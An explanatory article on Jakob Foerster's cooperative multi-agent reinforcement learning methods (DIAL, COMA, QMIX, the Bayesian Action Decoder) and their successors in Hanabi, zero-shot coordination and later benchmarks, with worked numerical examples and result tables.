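# Jakob Foerster's early multi-agent reinforcement learning work: DIAL, COMA, QMIX and the Bayesian Action Decoder

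## The shared problem and the four papers

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in one environment. Between 2016 and 2019 Jakob Foerster, for most of that time a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, co-wrote four papers on the cooperative form, in which all the agents receive the same reward. His supervisor, Shimon Whiteson, co-wrote all four. Each paper introduced a method. DIAL lets agents learn to send each other useful messages. COMA estimates how much each agent contributed to the team's reward. QMIX combines one value per agent into a value for the team. The Bayesian Action Decoder lets agents infer what a teammate knows from that teammate's actions.

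### A team with one score

In a strategy game, a squad of five soldiers might fight five enemies, with a separate agent controlling each soldier. Each agent observes only what is within its soldier's firing range, and at every time step it picks one action, such as moving north or shooting at a particular enemy. The game gives the whole squad a single score, so an agent whose soldier hid throughout a victory receives the same score as the agent whose soldier won the fight.

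Researchers model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, the online copy of a 2008 journal article, give a formal definition. One step of the process runs like this:

- The environment is in some state s, which no agent observes in full.
- Each agent chooses an action u, and the choices together form the joint action **u**.
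- The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, **u**) and pays the team one reward, r(s, **u**).
- Each agent receives its own private observation, and the next step begins.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and joint action, and not on anything earlier.

A single observation rarely reveals the full state, so each agent acts on its history τ, the record of everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy π(u | τ) gives the probability of each action u given τ. The aim is to find a set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value Q(s, **u**) is the expected return if the team takes joint action **u** in state s and follows its policies from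 then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s before the agents have chosen their actions.

Oliehoek and colleagues point out that partial observability and having several agents are separate difficulties. Even if the soldiers could instantly radio everything they saw to each other, their combined observations might still miss an enemy behind a hill. Without the radio, they also have no shared signal to help them coordinate.

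The combination makes exact solutions impractical for all but tiny problems. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that even with a small number of agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains the result by counting policies. A policy without randomness must specify an action for every possible history of observations. With two observations, two actions and five time steps, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 histories, and so 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, policies for one agent. Two agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies. In the four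 papers, Foerster and his co-authors therefore train neural networks to find good policies, with no guarantee that these are the best.

### Central control, independent learning and a compromise

One way to train the squad is to treat it as a single agent, with a central controller that receives all five observations and chooses all five actions. If each unit has ten actions, the controller has to choose among 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions, and a sixth unit raises that to a million. The controller also needs every unit's observation at the moment of acting, which is impossible if the units cannot communicate. Amato notes that they don't need to communicate when every unit can see the full state, because each can then run its own copy of the central policy and carry out its own part of the joint action.

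The opposite approach is independent learning, for which the usual reference is Tan (1993), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own experience and treats its teammates as part of the environment. A unit now has only ten actions to evaluate, but its environment keeps changing because its teammates are learning too. Foerster's doctoral thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a typical failure. An agent takes the best available action while a teammate tries something random, the team does badly, and the agent wrongly learns to avoid the good action. Stored experience also becomes outdated, because the teammates behaved differently when it was collected.

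Independent learners can also fail to coordinate even when their values are correct. Suppose two units win if they attack on the same side, left or right, and lose if they split up. Each unit's Q-values are the same for left and right, so one may go left while the other goes right.

Still, independent learning is a serious competitor. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, call independent Q-learning a "surprisingly strong benchmark", although it has no convergence guarantee. Tan, however, found that cooperating agents could significantly outperform independent ones, but might learn slowly at first.

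The compromise between the two approaches is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually takes place in a simulator or a laboratory, where the algorithm can access the full state and agents can exchange information freely. The algorithm can use any information during training, as long as the finished policies need only local observations.

This arrangement predates the work of Foerster and his co-authors. Amato traces the idea back through the first work on Dec-POMDPs to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s. Oliehoek and colleagues described it for planning, where the transition probabilities are known in advance. A central computation works out the plans, and the agents then execute them. Kraemer and Banerjee (2016), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for Decentralized Planning*, extended it to learning without known transition probabilities.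 Their agents "rehearse" with information that will be missing during execution, and learn policies that do not explicitly rely on it. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, the COMA paper, cite both groups for the paradigm and say that the best way to exploit centralised learning "remains open". The four papers contribute to answering that question.

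The simplest way to exploit it is parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), the DIAL paper, explains why the agents can still behave differently. Each receives different observations, so the network's internal memory develops differently for each. Each also receives its own index number as an input, which allows it to specialise. Sharing leaves far fewer parameters to learn, and every agent's experience improves the common network. At execution time, each agent runs its own copy of the network.

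Centralised training is now by far the most popular approach to the problem, though Amato warns that it does not always perform best. Under mild assumptions, actor-critic methods with a centralised critic are equivalent in theory to their decentralised counterparts, and the two often perform similarly in experiments.

### Learning values and learning policies

The four papers build on two families of single-agent algorithms. Q-learning estimates Q-values and then acts greedily, which means choosing the action with the highest estimate. After an agent takes action u in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm compares its old estimate Q(s, u) with a target:

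r + γ max Q(s′, u′), where the maximum runs over the next actions u′.

It then moves the estimate slightly towards the target. Suppose the old estimate is 20, the reward is 5, the best next action has an estimated value of 25, and γ is 1. The target is 30, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate from 20 to 21. During training the agent also occasionally picks a random action to keep exploring.

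Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and trains it to reduce the squared gap between estimate and target. To help stabilise training, a replay memory stores past experience for repeated use, and a second copy of the network, frozen for many updates at a time, supplies the targets. Under partial observability the network is usually recurrent, meaning it has an internal memory that summarises the agent's history. DIAL and QMIX are both deep Q-learning methods. For a team, the maximum is hard to compute because in principle it runs over all 100,000 joint actions. QMIX avoids this search with a mixing network that combines the agents' individual values.

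Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, the algorithm plays an episode and changes the network's parameters in the direction

R ∇ log π(u | τ),

where R is the return that followed action u. The gradient ∇ log π points towards parameters that make the action more probable, so actions with high returns get the larger push. The estimates are very noisy. If one action leads to a return of 200 and another to 210, the algorithm pushes both up strongly, and which of them gains depends largely on which the agent happened to try. Subtracting a baseline of 205 turns the two numbers into −5 and +5. As long as the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action, it leaves the average direction of learning unchanged: the action probabilities always sum to one, so pushing all of them by the same amount cancels out.

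An actor-critic method adds a second network, the critic, which estimates values while the policy, or actor, learns. A common baseline is the critic's estimate of V(s). The difference Q(s, u) − V(s) is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an action is than the agent's expected average. Since the agent needs only the actor after training, the critic can use the full state of the game. COMA uses a critic this way, with a separate baseline for each agent. The Bayesian Action Decoder also trains by policy gradients, with a network that acts on public knowledge. Actor-critic methods use data inefficiently because they normally learn from experience gathered under the current policy, and Rashid and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring Q-learning.

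### The StarCraft task

COMA and QMIX were both tested on unit micromanagement in the strategy game StarCraft. Micromanagement is the control of how individual units move and fire in a fight, whereas a full game also involves building an economy and raising an army. In the COMA paper, Foerster and colleagues gave each unit its own agent and set the team against an identical force controlled by the game's built-in AI, which follows reasonable but suboptimal rules. In the four match-ups, each side had three marines, five marines, five wraiths (aircraft), or a mix of two dragoons, which shoot, and three zealots, which fight at close range.

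A unit can move in a chosen direction, attack a chosen enemy, stop, or do nothing. At each step the team receives a shared reward equal to the damage it dealt minus half the damage it took. A kill adds 10 points, and a win adds 200 plus the team's remaining health.

Earlier StarCraft research had mostly relied on a central controller that could see the entire map. It also used the game's attack command, which moves a unit into range before it fires. Foerster and colleagues limited each agent's view to the firing range of the ranged units. An agent therefore cannot see most of the battlefield and can attack only enemies already in range, so the attack command no longer moves it toward a target. It also cannot tell a dead enemy from a distant one and may waste a turn on an attack that has no effect.

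They measured how much these limits reduced win rates by using a hand-written script that makes units run forward and concentrate fire on one enemy at a time. In fights with five marines on each side, the script won 98% with a full view and 66% with the restricted view. With three marines on each side, its win rate fell from 74% to 35%. The drop was smaller in the other two match-ups, from 82% to 70% for the wraiths and from 68% to 63% for the mixed group.

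In this task, centralised training also lets the critic use information that the agents can't observe. Each agent observes only the units in its circle of view, including details such as their distance, relative position and type. The critic's input covers every unit on the map, and adds the health of the team's own units and the time until each can fire again.

Rashid and colleagues moved the task to StarCraft II because its developers still actively supported the game and its research interface was more stable. The win rates in the COMA and QMIX papers therefore come from different games, so comparing them directly would mean little.

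### Who did what

Foerster's role in the four papers varied. The DIAL paper lists Foerster and Yannis Assael as equal contributors. The COMA paper, which won an outstanding student paper award at its conference, lists Foerster and Gregory Farquhar as equal contributors. QMIX is mainly the work of Tabish Rashid and Mikayel Samvelyan. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019), the last of the four, came out of Foerster's time at the AI company DeepMind, where Francis Song and most of the other co-authors worked.

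| Method and paper | Year and venue | Problem | Foerster's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL: Foerster and colleagues | 2016, NeurIPS | Learning what to communicate | Joint first author with Yannis Assael |
| COMA: Foerster and colleagues | 2018, AAAI (preprint 2017) | Working out each agent's contribution to a shared reward | Joint first author with Gregory Farquhar |
| QMIX: Rashid and colleagues | 2018, ICML | Splitting the team's value into one value per agent | Fifth of six authors |
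| Bayesian Action Decoder: Foerster and colleagues | 2019, ICML | Inferring what a teammate knows from its actions | Joint first author with Francis Song |

Foerster and Richard Chen also jointly led the 2017 work on Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which agents with conflicting interests take account of each other's learning. The papers in Foerster's 2018 thesis include LOLA, DIAL, COMA and the Bayesian Action Decoder, but not QMIX. According to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster* profile, Foerster returned to Oxford in autumn 2021 to join the engineering department, after working at Facebook AI Research in California.

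## Learning to communicate: DIAL and the Bayesian Action Decoder

Agents that observe different things can do better by sharing their observations. In the DIAL paper, Foerster and colleagues gave agents a channel for short messages but no code for using it, so the agents had to develop one. Trial and error is a poor way to find such a code, because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver interprets it correctly. If the receiver misreads it, the sender learns to stop sending it.

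### RIAL: choosing messages like actions

The simpler of the paper's two methods, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message like any other action. Each agent has a recurrent Q-network with one set of outputs for ordinary actions and another for messages. At each step, the agent usually picks the highest-valued option from each set. Keeping the sets separate makes the network smaller. With five actions and four messages, it needs nine outputs instead of one for each of the 20 combinations. Foerster and colleagues switched off the replay memory to avoid training on outdated experience. They tested RIAL with and without parameter sharing.

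A RIAL sender learns about its messages only through the team's reward. That reward reflects how well the team did after the message was sent, but gives no information about how a different message would have changed the receiver's behaviour.

### DIAL: sending errors back through the channel

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) provides that information by connecting the agents' networks during training:

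1. The sender's network outputs a real number m as its message, alongside the Q-values for its actions.
2. The training algorithm adds random noise with standard deviation σ, then applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
3. The receiver's network takes that number as an input and estimates its own Q-values.
4. The algorithm compares the receiver's estimates with their targets, as in ordinary deep Q-learning. It then traces the error back through the channel and adjusts the sender's network to reduce it.

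After training, DIAL removes the connection, and the sender transmits 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise. The agents then use only the one-bit channel the task allows.

Training with noise prepares the agents for this change. Without it, a sender could give 0.30 and 0.31 different meanings, and rounding would then erase the difference. With σ = 2, the value used in most of the experiments, noise within one standard deviation turns a message of m = 0.5 into anything from 0.18 to 0.92, so the receiver learns little from it. A message of m = 5 arrives as 0.95 to 0.999. The sender therefore learns to use large positive or negative numbers, which the receiver can still tell apart after rounding. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential for successful training. In the appendix they calculate that with σ above 2 the receiver can reliably distinguish only two messages, so the channel carries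 one bit.

### Why the gradient helps: a parity game

A small game in the same appendix shows what DIAL gains. The sender sees a random bit s₁ and sends a one-bit message. The receiver sees the message and its own random bit s₂, then picks an action a₂ of 1 or 2. The reward is (−1)^(s₁+s₂+a₂), so the team gets +1 if the sum of the three numbers is even and −1 otherwise. A receiver that knows s₁ can always earn +1.

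Before the agents have a code, the receiver's choice does not depend on s₁. The table works through the case s₁ = 0, with all the receiver's Q-values still at about zero. The slope is how fast the receiver's estimate rises as the message rises. The slopes are invented, to stand in for a network's random starting weights.

| s₂ | a₂ | Reward | Error (estimate − reward) | Slope | Error × slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
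| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 0 | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | | −0.025 |

A RIAL sender learns from the average reward, which is zero for every message, so training doesn't favor any of them. DIAL multiplies each error by the slope before averaging, and the products don't cancel. Their average is −0.025, which means that a higher message would reduce the receiver's error, so the sender raises m. If s₁ is 1, every reward changes sign, the average becomes +0.025 and the sender lowers m. The two values of s₁ now produce different messages, so the receiver can learn from them.

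### The riddle and the digits

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on a version of a well-known riddle. Each day a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner to a room containing only a light switch. The prisoner can set the switch, which serves as the one-bit message, and can also announce that everyone has visited the room. The team receives a reward of 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 if time runs out.

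With four prisoners and a limit of ten days, a single prisoner has 88,572 possible histories and four options after each, which makes 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies. With three prisoners, all versions of RIAL and DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with parameter sharing was fastest. In the strategy it found, a prisoner who enters after the second day needs only one bit to tell whether one or two prisoners have visited before, because a third would already have ended the game.

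With four prisoners, DIAL with parameter sharing again did best. RIAL without parameter sharing did no better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL without sharing performed about as well as RIAL, so sharing one network also mattered a great deal.

The other tasks used images of handwritten digits. In the multi-step game, two agents each see a digit and must guess the other's after five steps. Each can send one bit per step, but the fifth arrives too late to use. The other four bits allow 16 codes, enough for ten digits, but the team gets no reward until the final guess. RIAL failed to learn this game. DIAL with parameter sharing reached optimal performance, and its agents developed a binary code for the digits. In a second game, each agent can use its single bit to report either its digit's colour or whether the digit is odd or even, and odd or even is worth more. DIAL clearly outperformed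 RIAL there too.

These are small problems with at most four agents, and in each the message affects only the agent that receives it. Game theorists call this kind of communication "cheap talk".

### Hanabi and the meaning of a hint

Three years later, in the Bayesian Action Decoder paper, Foerster and colleagues raised two objections to methods like DIAL. The methods work only with cheap talk, and they leave out reasoning about what others believe, which is important in how people communicate. The first objection applies because DIAL replaces a one-bit message with a continuous value, such as 0.37, during training, and an action like discarding a card has no such intermediate values.

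The paper's main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as an AI benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge* and released software for it. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5, scoring a point per card for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or number. Discarding recovers a token, and three wrong plays end the game.

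A hint such as "these two cards are red" has a literal meaning that would hold even if the player had chosen it at random. The same hint can convey much more if both players share a convention, such as that a red hint means "play your newest card".

Conventions are difficult to learn because agents must sometimes act at random to discover better ones, and this randomness makes their actions harder to interpret.

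### A public rule and a public belief

The Bayesian Action Decoder resolves this conflict by exploring with whole rules instead of single actions. It builds on an idea from control theory that Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published in 2013. The players keep a public belief, which assigns a probability to each possible set of hidden cards using only what everyone knows. Every player can calculate the same belief, so nobody has to reason about what a teammate thinks they believe.

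A turn then has three steps:

1. A neural network reads the public belief and the cards on the table. It produces a rule that assigns an action to everything the acting player might privately see.
2. The acting player looks up what it actually sees and takes the corresponding action.
3. All players rule out every possibility for which the rule would have required a different action, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

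Suppose one player can see a card that the other can't, and the public belief gives four possible cards a probability of 1/4 each. The rule assigns "hint red" to two of them and "discard" to the other two. If the player hints red, only two cards remain possible, each with probability 1/2. What the other player learns from the action depends on what the first player would have done with the other cards.

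The network produces probabilities, so players drawing from them separately could end up with different rules. They avoid this by agreeing on a random seed before the game, which makes every player draw the same rule. The team can still try a new rule each turn, but within a turn every action has a definite meaning.

Hanabi is too large for exact calculation because two players can start with about 6.2 × 10¹³ different pairs of hands. Foerster and colleagues therefore tracked a separate probability for each card and estimated updates to these probabilities from 3,000 sampled hands during training and 20,000 in the final test.

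### What the explicit belief added

The table gives average scores for two-player Hanabi. The recurrent baselines received card counts and hints as probabilities but made no Bayesian inferences from actions. The stronger baseline also accounted for how hints about different cards interact.

| Player | Average score (of 25) | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-coded) | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower (hand-coded) | 23.37 | 52.6% |
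| Simpler recurrent baseline | 23.622 | 36.5% |
| Stronger recurrent baseline | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 24.174 | 58.6% |

The score was about nine points above the best previously published result for a learning agent, but the paper's own recurrent baselines achieved most of that improvement too. The fairest measure of what the explicit belief contributed is the gap to the stronger baseline, which was about a quarter of a point in average score and 11 percentage points in the share of perfect games.

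Foerster and colleagues compared the public belief with the true hands and estimated that about 40% of the players' information came from conventions and the rest from literal hints and card counting. For example, after a red or yellow hint, the other agent played its newest card more than 80% of the time. David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, reviewed some games and found the agents very strong early on but prone to small mistakes near the end. In one game, an agent wasted a turn on a hint that made its partner's belief less accurate.

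All of this depends on the partners sharing the same policy and random seed, because a player who doesn't know the rule cannot interpret the actions.

### The Simplified Action Decoder

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the explicit belief within a year. They objected that it required computationally demanding sampling and expert knowledge of the game. Their replacement uses a recurrent network that learns to interpret actions, and it handles exploration much more simply.

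In the four-card example, suppose the player picks one of the two actions at random 20% of the time. After a red hint, the two "hint red" cards now have a probability of 45% each and the other two 5% each, so the hint no longer rules out any card. During training, the Simplified Action Decoder therefore gives teammates an additional input: the action the agent considers best, even when it takes a different one to explore. After training, the agents stop exploring and always take the action they consider best, so the extra input is unnecessary.

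The simpler method's best of 13 training runs averaged 24.08 in two-player Hanabi, compared with 23.92 for the Bayesian Action Decoder. Both scores use a stricter rule that gives no points for a game lost through three mistakes. The Bayesian Action Decoder had more perfect games, 58.6% against 56.1%, and had been trained with the more lenient scoring. Hu and Foerster's recurrent Q-learning baseline reached 23.97 without the extra input, so an explicit belief was not needed to score this well. The simpler method also worked with three to five players.

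### Playing with strangers

High scores like these come from self-play, where agents play with their training partners. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, paired Simplified Action Decoder agents from separate training runs. The average score fell from 23.97 to 2.52. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

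The paper named the problem zero-shot coordination. Designers may agree on a training method in advance, but their agents must cooperate without having practiced together. In the paper's simplest example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but strangers can't know which, so they average 0.11 if they each pick one of the nine at random. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

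Other-Play trains agents to make such choices by randomly relabelling whatever is interchangeable in the game, which in Hanabi is the colours. An agent's "red" may be its partner's "blue", so a convention that depends on red in particular stops working. The best version scored 22.07 with partners from separate training runs. In a small trial, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

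Some arbitrary conventions survive relabelling, such as using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Hu, Lerer and colleagues removed these too in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Their agents interpret every past action as if a random player had taken it, while expecting sensible play from then on. A green hint then means only that the card is green. Repeating the method with the resulting policy in place of the random player adds conventions one layer at a time. In theory, separate training runs always reach the same policy.

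"Off-Belief Learning" illustrates the difference with a game that has a cheap-talk channel much like DIAL's. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no penalty or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Self-play agents invent a light code, then score +10 or −10 with agents they didn't train with, depending on whether their codes match. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning give up the 5 points and reliably finish with 5.

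In Hanabi, the first layer averaged 20.92 points without conventions. The fourth averaged 24.10 when paired with itself and 23.76 with partners from separate training runs, while Other-Play on the same network dropped from 24.14 to 21.77 between the same two pairings. Conventions therefore add about three points in this game, and partners can gain nearly all of that without having trained together.

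Foerster did this work at Facebook and continued it at Oxford, where zero-shot coordination became a research theme at the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR). In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) obtained competitive results by training a series of agents at the same time, each learning to play with the agent one level below. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play to equivalences beyond simple relabelling. Foerster now leads BOLD, a government-backed laboratory whose academic leads are combining their individual groups, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026).

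### Language models as teammates

Researchers now test language models on the same games. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in Hanabi, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the leading systems. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, below both specialised agents and experienced human players. The only pair of different models tested together scored between what each model scored when teamed with copies of itself, without the collapse seen in self-play agents.

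*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026), a paper from Foerster's group at BOLD, reports that coordination can fail even in very simple games. In the cat-and-dog game, pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points available from the safe option. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean cat, but in one game its partner, GPT-5.2, decided that dog was the natural reading. Two much smaller models chose the safe option. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 choose it more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

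A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the tested models to choose the safe option consistently, but in other games it made agents too cautious to form useful conventions as they played. Language models also have an advantage over earlier agents because they can use the names of things as clues. In one version of the small card game from the Bayesian Action Decoder paper, separately written programs nearly always coordinated by matching letters to numbers in alphabetical order.

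Both papers continue the work on Hanabi, and neither builds on DIAL. Ramesh and colleagues name the Bayesian Action Decoder, its simplified successor and Off-Belief Learning as forerunners. Hayler and colleagues cite the Bayesian Action Decoder and Off-Belief Learning but not DIAL. The models in both papers also learn nothing from a partner's errors during a game. Language models that exchange internal activations instead of text would resemble DIAL more closely, because its agents also exchanged real numbers during training. After training, however, DIAL reduced each message to a single bit.

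## COMA: working out each agent's contribution

A soldier who hides throughout a victory still receives the full team reward, even if the team communicates well. COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, addresses this problem by estimating how the team would have done if one agent alone had acted differently.

### Difference rewards

The idea builds on difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed in the early 2000s. Each agent a receives its own reward:

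Dᵃ = r(s, **u**) − r(s, (**u**⁻ᵃ, cᵃ))

The first term is the reward the team received. The second is the reward it would have received if the agent had taken a default action cᵃ, such as standing still, while its teammates' actions, **u**⁻ᵃ, stayed the same. If a squad earns 30 points in a step and would have earned 22 with one soldier standing still, that soldier's difference reward is 8. A soldier who hid gets about zero. The agent cannot affect the second term, so any action that raises Dᵃ also raises the team's reward.

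Nobody observes the second term, so a program has to calculate it by resetting a simulator to state s and replaying the step with the default action, once for every agent. Foerster and colleagues point out that StarCraft does not allow this. Other researchers had replaced the simulator with a learned model of the reward, but that approach still needs a default action, and many tasks have no obvious choice.

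Wolpert and Tumer also described a version without a default action, the aristocrat utility, which compares the reward with its average over the agent's own possible actions. In value-based methods this is circular, because the utility and the policy depend on each other. COMA uses the same comparison in a policy gradient method, where subtracting the average does not change the expected direction of learning.

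### The counterfactual baseline

COMA trains a central critic to estimate Q(s, **u**), the team's expected return from a joint action. It then calculates a separate advantage for each agent:

Aᵃ(s, **u**) = Q(s, **u**) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) Q(s, (**u**⁻ᵃ, u′)), where the sum runs over all actions u′ available to agent a.

The first term is the critic's value for the actions the team took. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages the critic's values over every action agent a could have taken, weighted by the probability that the agent would have chosen each one.

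Suppose the critic's estimates are 10 for attacking and 4 for retreating, given the teammates' actions, and the agent attacks 75% of the time. The baseline is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5, so attacking has an advantage of +1.5 and retreating has one of −4.5.

An ordinary state value also averages over the teammates' actions. It might be 12 here, because the teammates usually do better than they did this time. Subtracting 12 gives −2 for attacking and −8 for retreating, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat whichever action it took. Even if it attacked, which was the better choice, the update penalizes it for its teammates' mistakes.

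Over many samples these errors cancel out. To see this, let a single parameter θ set the probability of attacking through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ). The gradient ∇ log π is then 0.25 for attacking and −0.75 for retreating. The table shows this gradient times the value left after subtracting each baseline. A positive update makes attacking more likely.

| Baseline | Update after attacking | Update after retreating | Average update | Variance |
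|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | −3 | 1.125 | 5.67 |
| State value (12) | −0.5 | 6 | 1.125 | 7.92 |
| COMA (8.5) | 0.375 | 3.375 | 1.125 | 1.69 |

All three methods move the policy towards attacking at the same average rate, but COMA does so with much less noise.

The averages match because neither baseline depends on the agent's own action. Subtracting such a baseline b shifts the average update by b Σ π ∇ log π. This equals b times the gradient of Σ π, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

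The advantages also shrink as the policy becomes more certain. An agent that attacks 99% of the time has a baseline of 9.94, which leaves an advantage of 0.06 for attacking. Foerster and colleagues say this is why COMA trains more steadily than a method with a central state-value critic.

### The critic and the convergence proof

For a squad of five units with ten actions each, a standard Q-network would need 100,000 outputs, one for each joint action. COMA's critic instead takes the teammates' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each of the agent's own ten actions, so a single pass gives every Q-value in the advantage formula.

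Foerster and colleagues also prove that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy. The baselines do not affect the average update, which is therefore the same as for an ordinary actor-critic method that controls the whole team, so an existing proof for single agents applies. That proof requires policies that change smoothly with their parameters, and a critic that learns much faster than the policies while both learn slowly. The critic must also take a mathematical form that matches the policy and learn from complete returns. In the experiments the critic learned from a mixture of short-term and long-term estimates, so the proof does not strictly cover the version they tested.

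### Results in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues ran COMA and the competing methods 35 times each on the four StarCraft match-ups, with the restricted view. The table gives win rates in per cent. The independent column shows the better of two versions whose critic receives only what the agent observes.

| Match-up | Hand-written script | Independent critic | Central state-value critic | Central Q-critic, state-value baseline | COMA, mean | COMA, best run |
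|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 98 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 95 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 98 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 65 |

COMA had the highest average of the learning methods on every map. The best test of its counterfactual baseline is the comparison with the central Q-critic that subtracts a state value, because the two methods are otherwise nearly identical. In that comparison, the counterfactual baseline added between 4 and 10 points. The 4-point gain with three marines could be due to chance, and most of the improvement over independent learning on that map came from centralising the critic. On the mixed map, COMA averaged 47%, well below the script's 63%.

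The paper also calls COMA competitive with earlier centralised controllers that had a full view of the map, based on COMA's best runs. With five marines, the best run won 95% of games, whereas two published controllers won 99% and 100%. With wraiths, it won 98%, compared with 70% and 74% for the controllers, although they had trained on a larger map. On the mixed map, it won 65%, compared with 61% and 90%.

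### What the baseline does to the noise

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how much the baseline helps as teams grow. A central critic makes each agent's gradient noisier than a critic that considers only that agent's action, because its values vary with whatever the teammates happen to do. Without a baseline, the extra variance is at most

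(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²),

where n is the number of agents, ε is the largest advantage any one agent's action can have, and B is the largest possible size of ∇ log π. COMA's baseline removes the factor n − 1. The limit for a team of 27 is then the same as for a team of two.

The proof assumes that the critic's values are exact. The noise from the agent's own random choices also remains, and it can be large when a single action can make up for everyone else's errors. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, which gives more weight to actions with large gradients, usually the rare ones. In the attack-or-retreat example, this baseline is 5.5 and both updates equal 1.125, so the agent's own choice adds no noise. A practical version of the baseline improved COMA's rewards on three easy maps of SMAC, a later StarCraft benchmark where COMA had otherwise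 done poorly.

### Simpler methods overtake COMA

Two other methods use a central critic without the counterfactual baseline. Multi-agent advantage actor-critic (MAA2C) is another name for the central state-value method that COMA outperformed in 2017. Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) also learns a central state value, but it limits how much the policy can change in each update, so it can learn several times from the same batch of experience.

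Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine methods on 25 tasks and tuned each method separately for every environment. COMA was among the weakest on most tasks. It did worse than independent actor-critic learning on the majority of them, the reverse of the 2017 result.

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which tested 11 methods on tasks with no opposing team. COMA again performed among the worst overall, while MAA2C, MAPPO and two value-based methods were among the most consistent. The table shows average scores on some of the tasks from both benchmarks. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

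| Task | Benchmark | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 4 agents | Papoudakis and colleagues | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | Papoudakis and colleagues | 1.16 | 32.50 | 49.42 |
| Foraging, 5 agents | Papadopoulos and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
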